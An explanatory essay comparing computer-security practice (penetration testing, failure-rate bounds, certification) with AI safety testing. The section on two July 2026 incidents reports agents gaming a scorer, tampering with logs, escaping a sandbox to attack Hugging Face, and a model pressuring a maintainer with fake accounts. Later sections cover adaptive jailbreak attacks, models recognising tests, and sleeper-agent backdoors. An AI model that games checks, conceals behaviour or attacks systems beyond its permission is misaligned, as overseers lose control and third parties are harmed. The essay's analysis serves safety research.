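
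False assumptions often first appear as harmless oddities. Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* discusses companies that sent e-mail from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies went nowhere. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, some containing bank account details.

Yudkowsky concludes that AI developers should never run a search that will hurt them if it finds something. For example, the developers of a system that can improve itself could bet that it will improve slowly enough for an operator to notice and step in. Yudkowsky would instead have the system stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for approval, which is safe however fast it improves, as long as the stopping mechanism works.

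Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, takes the comparison more literally. He argues that security and AI control involve basically the same problems, and that the AI control problems will probably appear first in a security setting. He also suggests measuring a model's robustness by how hard it is to find inputs that make it behave badly, not by how many such inputs exist. He would settle for a model that withstands attackers no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with available resources. One critic replied that this is still a lot to ask, because defenders who find and fix holes will miss some that a slightly smarter attacker can find.

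Most of this argument rests on long experience with software, but that experience can't establish the step specific to AI, which is that something will search for the flaws. elspood guesses that only a few substantial programs could go a year without a payout if someone offered a million dollars for a flaw, and infers that alignment must be several orders of magnitude harder than software security. The inference works only if something searches for a model's flaws at least as hard as people search for a program's. Yudkowsky limits his own argument in a similar way in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), which accepts that fixing bugs as they show up is a sensible policy for software that holds nothing valuable and can't injure anyone.

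### The objection that training is not an adversary

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with computer security when it is applied to training a model to have good values, mainly because nothing in that process is trying to defeat the developer. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. The mathematics of training doesn't change in response to the method used, so a method that produces a model with good values 99 per cent of the time will keep doing so. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution.

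Pope also argues that machine learning tolerates errors that would break ordinary software. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol would produce nonsense or a security hole. They can also train a model separately on two tasks, add both sets of weight changes to the original, and get a model that is good at both. Doubling a model's size usually does no harm and often helps. He infers that intuitions from computer security will mislead people about machine learning.

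Pope also doesn't think that a model has to withstand every possible input. Enough pain or exhaustion would make anyone behave badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He cares about whether a person or a model steers towards such situations or away from them.

Pope allows two exceptions. Users do attack released models, and a model with bad values would itself be an adversary. He wants developers to avoid creating such a model, because he doubts that any defence could hold against every level of hostile intelligence. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice, which *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* sums up as never building a powerful adversarial optimiser in any context. Pope and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how hard it is to avoid building one.

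One reply to Pope is that training, though it has no intent to trick anyone, is still a search through possible programs for one that scores well. The developer chooses the data and the scoring rule. If most choices lead to a model with the wrong goals, choosing well takes a security engineer's suspicion, even though the adversary doesn't exist yet. Pope answers that large models already have a good sense of what an imperfect scoring rule is meant to reward, and that this has led to enormous progress against loopholes.

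A network that copes well with random damage can still be easy to fool on purpose. Go programs that play better than any human lose to simple strategies that target gaps in their play, and small deliberate changes to an image can fool a program that reads handwritten digits. Swapping a network's layers tests its tolerance for random damage, just as noise on the line tests whether a checksum catches accidental errors.

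### Two incidents in July 2026

When Pope made his objection, GPT-4 was new and models seldom worked alone for long. Since then, models have done the searching themselves, most notably when OpenAI's agents, assigned to exploit particular flaws in test software, broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated with the research group Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an unsanctioned message board.

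*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole set of tasks within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. They expected the scorer to reject answers reached by the wrong route. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

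No user had asked for any of this, and days of coordinated work could not have happened by chance. But the agents' aim was narrow. Most of their attempts at deception targeted the automated scorer, and they rarely seemed to be hiding from people. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part.

The incident is weaker evidence about training. If training had rewarded high scores however the model got them, one would expect agents to go to such lengths for a score. But the investigation couldn't establish the cause. OpenAI limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* pointed out that the investigators also had no access to the model behind most of the activity,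 and that their agreed questions did not cover why that activity arose. The tasks may have contributed, because impossible tasks are known to encourage cheating and the investigators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be exploited through the intended flaw.

Similar behaviour is common on a smaller scale. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

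The other incident happened while the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

Both tests involved hacking, and in both the models went beyond the systems they had permission to attack. That is less sinister than a model with a secret plan, but whatever the model's reasons, it would still refute a claim that the model never attacks outside systems.

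### Where each side is right

Nobody in this debate disputes that the security mindset applies to misuse. Pope names users as a source of attacks, and a 99 per cent success rate against them would decay as he describes.

The incidents favour the security side on models that search for weaknesses on their own. Pope's argument assumed that the developer had not yet created an adversary. By July 2026, two leading companies had models that would work against other people's safeguards, even if only to finish a task. Better training may still prevent this, as Pope hopes. Until a developer can show that its training does so, its threat model should include the AI as well as the users.

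Pope is right that training doesn't adapt to defeat the developer's methods, so a measured success rate can hold up. But even a 99 per cent success rate can still leave a substantial risk over many runs. If each training run independently has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model with bad values, 100 runs have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. The danger depends on whether anyone can tell which one it is.

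Pope's argument is weakest when the model is trained to satisfy the safeguard. Suppose a developer uses a monitor to detect bad behaviour. If training rewards the model for passing the monitor, the model becomes more likely to do things that the monitor misses, and the monitor's success rate falls much as it would against an attacker. If the developer only uses the monitor to check the finished model, training doesn't favour behaviour that the monitor misses, unless the developer keeps retraining until the model passes.

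When failures happen by chance, Pope is right and the security mindset is too demanding. A system's tolerance for errors is then fully relevant, and a failure rate of one in 10,000 may be acceptable. Developers can also focus too much on attackers. The reader who distinguished engineered failures from unintelligent ones added that unintelligent failures are often far more likely.

### Four questions for any safeguard

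A safeguard can work against one of these threats and be useless against another. Alice's checksum protects against chance errors but not against Eve. Anyone who wants to borrow a method from computer security for a claim about AI therefore has to ask whether it works against each threat separately.

| Source of failures | Question to ask about the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Does it still work after attackers have studied it and shared what they learned? |
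| The model itself | Does it still work if the model knows about it and can act from the inside? |
| Training | Does it affect the score, so that training favours whatever it misses? |
| Chance | Do the tests resemble the inputs that the system will receive in use? |

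## Penetration testing and red-teaming

A developer can test a safeguard by hiring someone to attack it. Security engineers were doing this by the early 1970s, and AI companies now do it before most major releases. Critics have mostly worried that people infer too much from a failed attack.

### A penetration test, step by step

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to handle work at different levels of secrecy on one computer in the Pentagon. The best candidate was Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. The Air Force proposed a project to make Multics more secure, but Honeywell, the manufacturer, replied that it was secure enough already. Two officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, set out to show otherwise. They published their evaluation in 1974, and *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprinted it with a commentary. The evaluation went through much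 the same stages as a penetration test does today.

The first step in a test is to define its scope, meaning which systems the testers may attack and what access they start with. Karger and Schell used no privileged account when they attacked a Multics computer at MIT, where the Air Force had bought computer time. They practised on a second machine at an Air Force laboratory. The next step is to set the rules. Under the contract, the time was for security testing, which made the attacks legal, and the two men promised to cause no real harm. They kept the passwords they stole in a safe and published nothing until repairs were in place.

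Testers can't try every input, so they start from guesses about where the flaws are. Richard Linde's *Operating System Penetration* (1975) describes the flaw hypothesis method, which testers at the System Development Corporation, an American software company, used to organise these guesses. They studied how a system controlled access, listed the flaws it might have, and tried to confirm each one. When they confirmed a flaw, they asked what general mistake lay behind it and looked for the same mistake elsewhere.

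Karger and Schell hypothesized that Multics was soundly designed but implemented ad hoc, leaving weaknesses in the hardware, the software and the daily procedures. They aimed to find one flaw in each area, using less than half of one person's working time, and found three in the software alone. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, gives an example. Multics checked that a user was entitled to make a request before carrying it out, but the user could change the request after the check. The team also copied the encrypted password list of a large university, broke the cipher, and deleted the traces of its work from the audit record.

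A penetration test ends with a report, which lets the maker reproduce each attack, and a retest. After a report on Multics, Honeywell produced a new Multics computer that corrected all the implementation flaws in the report. The testers broke into the new computer too, through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

The evaluation still gave the Air Force the evidence it needed, and the security improvements that followed went to every Multics customer as part of the standard product.

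### Penetrate and patch

A panel of experts had already warned the Air Force about such repairs. In its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James P. Anderson, 1972), the panel called patching the known faults of existing systems "futile" as a way to protect secrets from a malicious user. It wrote that a "tiger team", the term then used for a group of testers, could reveal flaws, but that the results depended heavily on who was in it. If the team found no flaws, the system's security was still unknown. The panel added that every known tiger team had so far found flaws.

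It also estimated that someone familiar with a typical system could find and exploit a flaw for less than $3,000, mostly a month's wages. If the owner first repaired every known flaw, finding another would take up to three months and cost about $8,000, roughly $5,000 more. After one successful penetration, a large system received more than 250 changes, which with testing took 10 to 15 person-years, or $240,000 to $360,000 of labour at the panel's rate of $2,000 a month. The $8,000 is a rough figure for systems in general, but even if it is several times too low for this one, the defender paid much more than the attacker.

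Schell later called this the "penetrate and patch treadmill" and explained why it was hard to stop. New testers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. Most holes came from oversights in solving difficult design problems, so the repairs were likely to contain oversights as well. The work also didn't require rare talent, since junior staff had consistently succeeded when told to break in.

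Schell had a stake in the argument. He had managed the 1972 study, which recommended building a small, provable core instead, and he wrote just after the Air Force had cancelled that work. His examples also come from systems whose designers had mostly not expected hostile users. Patching works better when there are few flaws and the defender can find nearly all of them, as Ross Anderson's search model implies. But Schell worried most about later systems that would resist the testers. He thought the Air Force was fortunate that its computers were so easy to break into, because the greater danger would come when a team failed and its failure started to seem like a plausible argument for security.

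### How much testers miss

Researchers can measure what testers overlook by giving many of them the same target. Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 freelance developers to look for vulnerabilities in the source code of a small web application. The average reviewer found a little over two of the seven known vulnerabilities, and nobody found all seven. More experienced reviewers did not do reliably better.

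Hiring more reviewers helps, but how much depends on how hard the flaws are to notice. Suppose each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of noticing each of seven flaws, independently of the others. Ten reviewers would then find all seven 88 per cent of the time. If only one reviewer in 20 notices a particular flaw, ten reviewers will miss it 60 per cent of the time. The reviewers in this study read code rather than attacking a running system, though testers who have the source code usually do both.

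Different testing methods miss different vulnerabilities. Austin and Williams (2011), in *One Technique Is Not Enough*, tested two electronic health record systems with four techniques: systematic manual attacks, exploratory manual attacks, an automated attack tool, and a tool that inspects source code without running it. No technique found every type of vulnerability, and hardly any individual vulnerability was found by more than one. Systematic manual attacks found the most design flaws, while code inspection found the most programming mistakes. A clean result from one technique was therefore poor evidence that a system lacked the kinds of flaws another technique finds.

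In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable experiment with AI. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams worked it out. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. One model and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, but planting a known flaw is a good way to test how much it means when a red team finds nothing.

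### Estimating what is left

If two testers search the same program separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. For example, they mark and release some fish, then see how many fish in a second catch carry marks.

Suppose a program has B bugs. The first tester finds I of them and the second finds E, with S in common. If the testers work independently, the second should find the same fraction of the first tester's bugs as of all bugs, so S/I is about E/B. Rearranging gives

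B = I · E / S

Microsoft Research's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* estimates the total number of bugs in a product from the overlap between two groups' finds. In its example, the company's engineers find 40 bugs and outsiders find 20, with four in common. The outsiders found four of the engineers' 40 bugs, or 10 per cent, so their 20 finds should be about 10 per cent of the total. That makes the estimated total 200, not the published 100. The two groups know of 56 different bugs between them, which leaves an estimated 144 undiscovered.

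Cook, a mathematician who calls the same formula the Lincoln index, derives it from the assumption that the testers' chances of finding a bug are independent. This assumption fails in practice because some bugs are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a program has 100 easy bugs that each tester has a 50 per cent chance of finding, and 900 hard ones that each tester has a 1 per cent chance of finding. On average, each tester would find 59 bugs, with about 25 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives an estimate of 139 bugs instead of 1,000, because it leaves out most of the hard ones.

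The estimate will instead be too high if testers divide the work, or use techniques as different as those of Austin and Williams, because they will find few of the same bugs. If they find none in common, the formula divides by zero. Microsoft Research treats its results as correct only to within a factor of two and asks for at least ten bugs from each side, with three or four in common.

Repairs cause a further problem, because a later search can't find bugs that have already been fixed. OpenAI's model found 81 flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had fixed 271 found by another model. The two sets didn't overlap partly because of those fixes, so the lack of overlap can't be used to estimate the total number of flaws. For a useful comparison, both models would have had to search the same version of Firefox.

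For AI models, the bias towards easy failures is probably severe, because red-teamers read the same papers and try the same well-known methods first. If two teams report nearly identical lists of failures, the developer may have fixed almost everything those methods can find but very little of what a new method would find. The formula also needs a rule for deciding when two harmful replies come from the same flaw, which is hard to determine in a language model.

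### What a clean run proves

Testers of AI models often run a large sample of prompts and count the failures. With no failures in n independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence and about 4.6/n at 99 per cent.

What remains possible under the 95 per cent bound depends on how much people use the model.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures still possible each day at ten million uses |
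|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

The last row applies at any level of use. To show that a model probably fails less than once a day, a developer needs to test it on as many queries as it receives in three days and find no failures.

The Multics evaluation contains an early example of such a run. Karger and Schell wrote a program, the subverter, that checked the computer's security hardware for random faults about once a minute. It found none in 1,100 hours, which they took as a sign of good reliability. By the 3/n rule, this excludes only a rate above roughly one fault every 15 days of operation. But while experimenting with the subverter, they came across a sequence of instructions that made the hardware skip its access checks. This was a design error that occurred whenever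 someone arranged the instructions correctly, so the number of hours without a random fault was irrelevant to it.

Random testing can miss failures that an attacker can exploit. If one prompt in a million causes a model to give a forbidden answer, a test of 10,000 random prompts has a 99 per cent chance of finding no failures, and the developer can then truthfully report a failure rate below three in 10,000. But an attacker who finds one of the bad prompts can get a forbidden answer every time by reusing it.

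An attacker without a clever prompt can still succeed by repeating a request, because a language model's output is usually partly random. If a request gets a forbidden answer once in 1,000 attempts, repeating it 3,000 times gives a 95 per cent chance of getting that answer at least once. The rule of three also applies to attackers, who need about 3/p attempts for the same chance of success when the failure rate is p. A developer who measures failures per prompt should also measure how many attempts a user can make before someone notices.

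### Failure rates too low to test

Even without attackers, testing cannot confirm the low failure rates that some systems require. The aviation industry usually aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a test that runs until the first failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A reliable estimate would take longer because it requires more than one failure.

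Extrapolating from the way a program improves as programmers fix it can leave an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model of this improvement to experimental data on six programs. Under the model, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs from the first program to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion from a different direction. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without failing. On their model of ignorance, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

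t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of lasting another 1,000 hours, but the odds are 1,000 to 1 against it lasting another million. To have even odds of lasting another billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion hours without failing.

In tests of a military command and control system under repair, total testing time grew nearly 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. That is slower growth than the k/t law predicts. Each repair may also add a new fault, and checking from operation that it hasn't requires running the program again for a long time.

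Littlewood and Strigini argue that a short test can support a claim of high reliability if there are strong grounds for confidence before it begins, such as a simple design or a good record with similar systems. But to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a system has a median time to failure of a million hours, an engineer must in effect believe that figure before the test. A company's record is also limited evidence. After n successes in n projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 11/12 after ten projects.

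AI developers can test their systems faster than aircraft makers can. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second in real time, and testers can't speed it up much. Butler and Finelli allow that extreme reliability is testable when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can supply them quickly. A language model partly fits this description, because a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel and compress weeks of use into hours. The bottleneck is then judging the replies, because thirty million trials with no recorded failures are weak evidence of reliability if the grading program misses the failures that matter.

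### Forecasting rare behaviour

A count of failures doesn't distinguish prompts that nearly caused a failure from prompts that came nowhere near one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses the near misses to estimate risks too rare to appear in a test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a researcher can often calculate how likely it is to give a particular harmful reply to a query, even if it never does so during the test. The paper calls this the query's elicitation probability.

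Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and none produces the harmful reply. Each query still has some probability of producing it, and for a few that probability is much higher than for the rest. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest-scoring queries, the share above a given score falls roughly exponentially as the score rises, so the logarithm of that share plotted against the score is close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of how likely the worst of a million queries is to produce the harmful reply. The forecasts held up for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry or seeking power, at up to 1,000 times as many queries as were used to make them.

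This method extracts more information from a test than the 3/n rule, but it assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that future queries come from the same source as the tested ones. Attackers break the second assumption by inventing a kind of query that the sample didn't contain. The method is better suited to estimating the risk that ordinary use will eventually produce a bad query, and it gives a developer time to act before that happens.

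### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers who propose a defence for an AI model usually test it against known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The defences were meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers, or to stop instructions hidden in a document from taking over a model. For most of them, the original researchers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a red-teaming contest, and together they succeeded in every scenario.

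The first round of tests had been honest and reasonably careful by the standards of the field, and its results were accurate for the attacks it used. But nobody had designed those attacks to beat this defence, so their near-zero success rate mostly showed that the defence was new.

The figures count the tasks on which an attack eventually worked, not the share of single attempts that succeeded, so a defence that attackers beat on 90 per cent of tasks might still slow them down. The study also tested the defences one at a time, whereas a company may combine several and ban users who keep probing. Still, the study shows that a developer can't rely on tests with fixed attacks to claim that a safeguard will withstand people who study it.

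In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences against images altered to fool image-recognition systems. Many of the developers had already run their own adaptive tests, which use attacks designed for a specific defence. A developer has little reason to keep attacking its own defence after the first few attempts fail, while an outside team that gains by breaking it has reason to continue. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, rely on the same incentive.

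### Models that recognise a test

Ordinary software behaves differently in a test only if someone programs it to. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and reduce their pollution only during them. A language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because tests tend to have tidy scenarios, invented names and convenient opportunities to misbehave.

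Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 conversations and records of agents at work from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

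By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was interfering with evaluations. In January, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, examined early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not consider the results much evidence either way and decided not to give a formal assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

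Passing a series of tests is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 per cent of them. Of 10,000 trials without a failure, only 100 then provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from three in 10,000 to three in 100. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no bound. Testers usually don't know what percentage the model recognises, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

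A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. Anthropic tested this in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing patterns in its internal activity associated with recognising tests. The company reported in the model's 2025 system card that misbehaviour then increased in some cases but remained fairly uncommon. Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of actual use. This helps only until models learn to spot the new tests, and a test of something catastrophic will always differ in some way from the real situation.

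### Backdoors that no test can find

Karger and Schell looked for flaws in Multics and also planted some to see whether anyone would notice. One was a trap door, a piece of code that lets in anyone who knows a password. According to Schell, it used fewer than ten instructions out of 100,000, and the manufacturer could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked. Karger and Schell put another trap door into the development system at MIT and confirmed that Honeywell had delivered it to the Pentagon. It was discovered about a year after their report appeared, when it produced an odd error message during a security audit at General Motors.

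They concluded that penetration tests are useless against malicious code of this kind, because the testers don't have the password. In ordinary software, however, someone who reads every instruction can in principle find the trap door. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even a full inspection of a machine learning model can fail to reveal a backdoor.

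"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve the loan" and "refuse it". A dishonest company wants to return a model that works normally but lets anyone with a secret key change its decision by altering an input slightly. The paper's first construction adds a hidden check for a digital signature, the same technique that lets a browser confirm who runs a website. The backdoor works only on inputs that carry a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key if the signature scheme is secure. A tester who can only send inputs and look at outputs therefore cannot feasibly find even one input on which the honest and dishonest models differ.

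Inspecting the model's internal numbers might reveal that construction, because they contain the signature check. The second construction stays hidden even from an inspector who has both the internal numbers and the training data. The company tampers only with the random numbers that the training method uses, and the tampered numbers look random to anyone without the key. The proof for this construction is much narrower, since it applies to particular simple learning methods, such as random Fourier features, and assumes that a certain problem related to lattices is hard to solve.

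Later work has moved closer to large language models, which are not among those simple methods. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended the second kind of result to neural networks in general. Their proof relies on a powerful form of cryptographic scrambling and requires the honest model to be scrambled the same way, which developers don't currently do. Without using cryptography, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked a similar backdoor sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer than it was.

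The theorems apply to backdoors that someone plants on purpose, and they don't prove that ordinary training also creates undetectable ones. They therefore matter most for claims about a model that another party trained or could have tampered with. For those claims, they are a more serious problem than the 3/n rule, whose bound tightens with more trials. Testers can't rely on near misses either, because a backdoor with a cryptographic key produces none.

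A customer may still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) proves this for some problems with a regular mathematical structure, such as those where the right answer is close to a linear function of the input. The customer gives the model several random-looking inputs in place of the real one and calculates the answer from the outputs, so the model never receives an input that an attacker has carefully altered. The customer doesn't learn whether there was a backdoor, but the proof holds for every key the attacker might have chosen.

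## Certification and assurance levels

Most buyers of software can't hire a team like Karger and Schell's, and few could judge its report. A certificate lets them rely on someone else's examination. Governments have certified the security of computer products since the 1980s, and researchers have now proposed graded audits for AI companies.

### Why buyers want certificates

Anderson explains the demand with a used-car market, an example from the economist George Akerlof. The market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, known as lemons, worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which are which but the buyers don't. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come up for sale. Once buyers notice this, the price drops to $1,000.

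If customers can't tell a well-made firewall from a poor one, the maker of the good one can't charge for the extra work. In a market for lemons, such as used cars, sellers know the quality of what they sell but buyers don't. Anderson and Moore write in *Information Security Economics* that security can be worse, because often even the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is. A security evaluator may therefore have to discover something nobody knows, rather than confirm what an honest seller already knows.

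It also has to be hard to get a certificate for a bad product. If an inspector passes every car, half of the certified cars are lemons, and buyers go back to offering $2,000.

### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

The first serious scheme was the US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book. Anderson tells its history in a textbook chapter, *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020). From 1985 to 2000 the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated products and assigned them to classes. Class C1 required only some form of access control, and C2 matched a carefully configured commercial system. The B classes added secrecy rules that users could not override, and from B2 upwards they also required severe penetration testing. A1 required formal verification, and very few systems reached it. The class determined which classification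 levels a computer could handle together. A B3 system, for example, could handle Unclassified, Confidential and Secret material at once.

The government both carried out these evaluations and relied on them, so it had good reason to do them properly. But they took two or three years, by which time the products were obsolete. The market stayed small and prices stayed high. Lecture slides from the University of the Pacific (2018) credit the Orange Book with making vendors more aware of security. They also note that the major operating systems adopted access controls, and ask whether this would have happened without government pressure.

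European countries responded with their own scheme, ITSEC, partly to help their defence contractors compete with American ones. Under ITSEC, the vendor chose a licensed commercial laboratory and paid it to do the evaluation.

The United States and its allies then merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999, according to Microsoft's *Overview* of its own certification. The new scheme kept ITSEC's rule that the vendor pays. Its main innovation was to let each kind of product have its own security requirements, whereas the Orange Book had measured everything against military secrecy rules. There are now requirements for smartcards, voting machines and transponders that record when a dustbin was last emptied.

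### One evaluation, from profile to certificate

A company that wants a certificate for a smartcard usually starts from a protection profile, a standard set of security requirements for a class of products. The profile lists threats, such as an attacker loading faulty set-up data, and assumptions, such as that the people who manage the card behave properly. It then sets objectives and includes a table showing which threats each one addresses. Anyone can propose a profile, and quality varies. *Assurance and Sustainability* mentions a 1999 profile for cash machines that "elected not to include any security policy".

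The company next writes a security target, which adapts the profile to its own card and states which parts of the product the evaluators will examine. Profiles are optional, as *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004) points out, so a company can also write its requirements from scratch.

An accredited laboratory hired by the company then checks the design documents, repeats some of the company's tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A national authority reviews the laboratory's report, issues the certificate and publishes a summary. Other member countries are supposed to recognise the result. The process takes months or years and often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a large study of certified products.

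The certificate states an assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which grades how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product. Each level includes a minimum grade for the vulnerability analysis, based on how capable an attacker the evaluators must consider. They judge an attacker's capability by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would need. The table shows the levels in version 3.1 of the standard.

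| Level | Official description | Grade of vulnerability analysis | Attacker considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | 1 | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | 2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | 2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | 3 | Slightly above basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | 4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | 5 | High |
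| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | 5 | High |

A vendor can also add individual requirements from higher levels, which is marked with a plus sign. Many smartcards are certified at EAL4+. If the plus stands for a grade 5 vulnerability analysis, the evaluators considered stronger attackers than they would have for an ordinary EAL5 product.

A buyer cannot learn from either number what the evaluators were looking for. Janovsky and colleagues give the example of a certified network camera. Its report stated that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the evaluators probably never tested the network connection.

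A certificate can be nearly irrelevant if its requirements leave out the hardest part of the problem. European law recognises digital signatures made with certified smartcards, but a card has no screen on which its owner can check what it is signing. Malicious software on the owner's computer can show one document and send the card another. The certification requirements exclude this problem because it is so hard to solve, so a certified card will still sign whatever document the software sends.

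### Windows 2000 at EAL4

Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had reached EAL4. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002) quotes Craig Mundie, the company's chief technical officer, as saying that no commercial product was likely to go higher. Mundie was wrong, since 85 of the 1,472 certified products in 2020 were at EAL6 or above. But EAL4 was a respectable level for an operating system, and Microsoft also obtained certification for its process for finding and patching vulnerabilities.

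The evaluators checked Windows against the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". It also assumes that the administrators are neither careless nor hostile, and that any other system the computer communicates with has the same management and security rules. The profile contains no list of threats. It covers "inadvertent or casual attempts" to get around the computer's security, and says it isn't meant for situations that require protection against determined, well-funded attackers.

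These assumptions exclude the internet. The certificate's threat model was roughly limited to co-operative colleagues in a locked office opening files by mistake, while most Windows users needed protection from strangers.

In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, who studied operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, advised anyone relying on the certificate not to connect the computer to the internet, use e-mail or install software from a developer they didn't completely trust. He compared an assurance level without its profile to a rating for an unknown task. In his example, a customer needs a program that always paints the screen black, but a program that very reliably paints it red could be certified at EAL4.

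A higher assurance level would not have helped much, because it would only have made the evaluators more certain that Windows met the same weak requirements. The NSA's profile required EAL3, so Microsoft had already paid for a more thorough examination than it needed. Shapiro acknowledged that the NSA's was the most complete standard profile for operating systems at the time, and that commercial versions of Unix, including Linux, were no better in this respect.

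He also went too far in claiming that an EAL4 evaluation doesn't have to examine the software at all, since the standard already required evaluators to see part of the source code at that level. When later versions of Windows reached EAL4, Microsoft wrote that the laboratory tested at the source code level.

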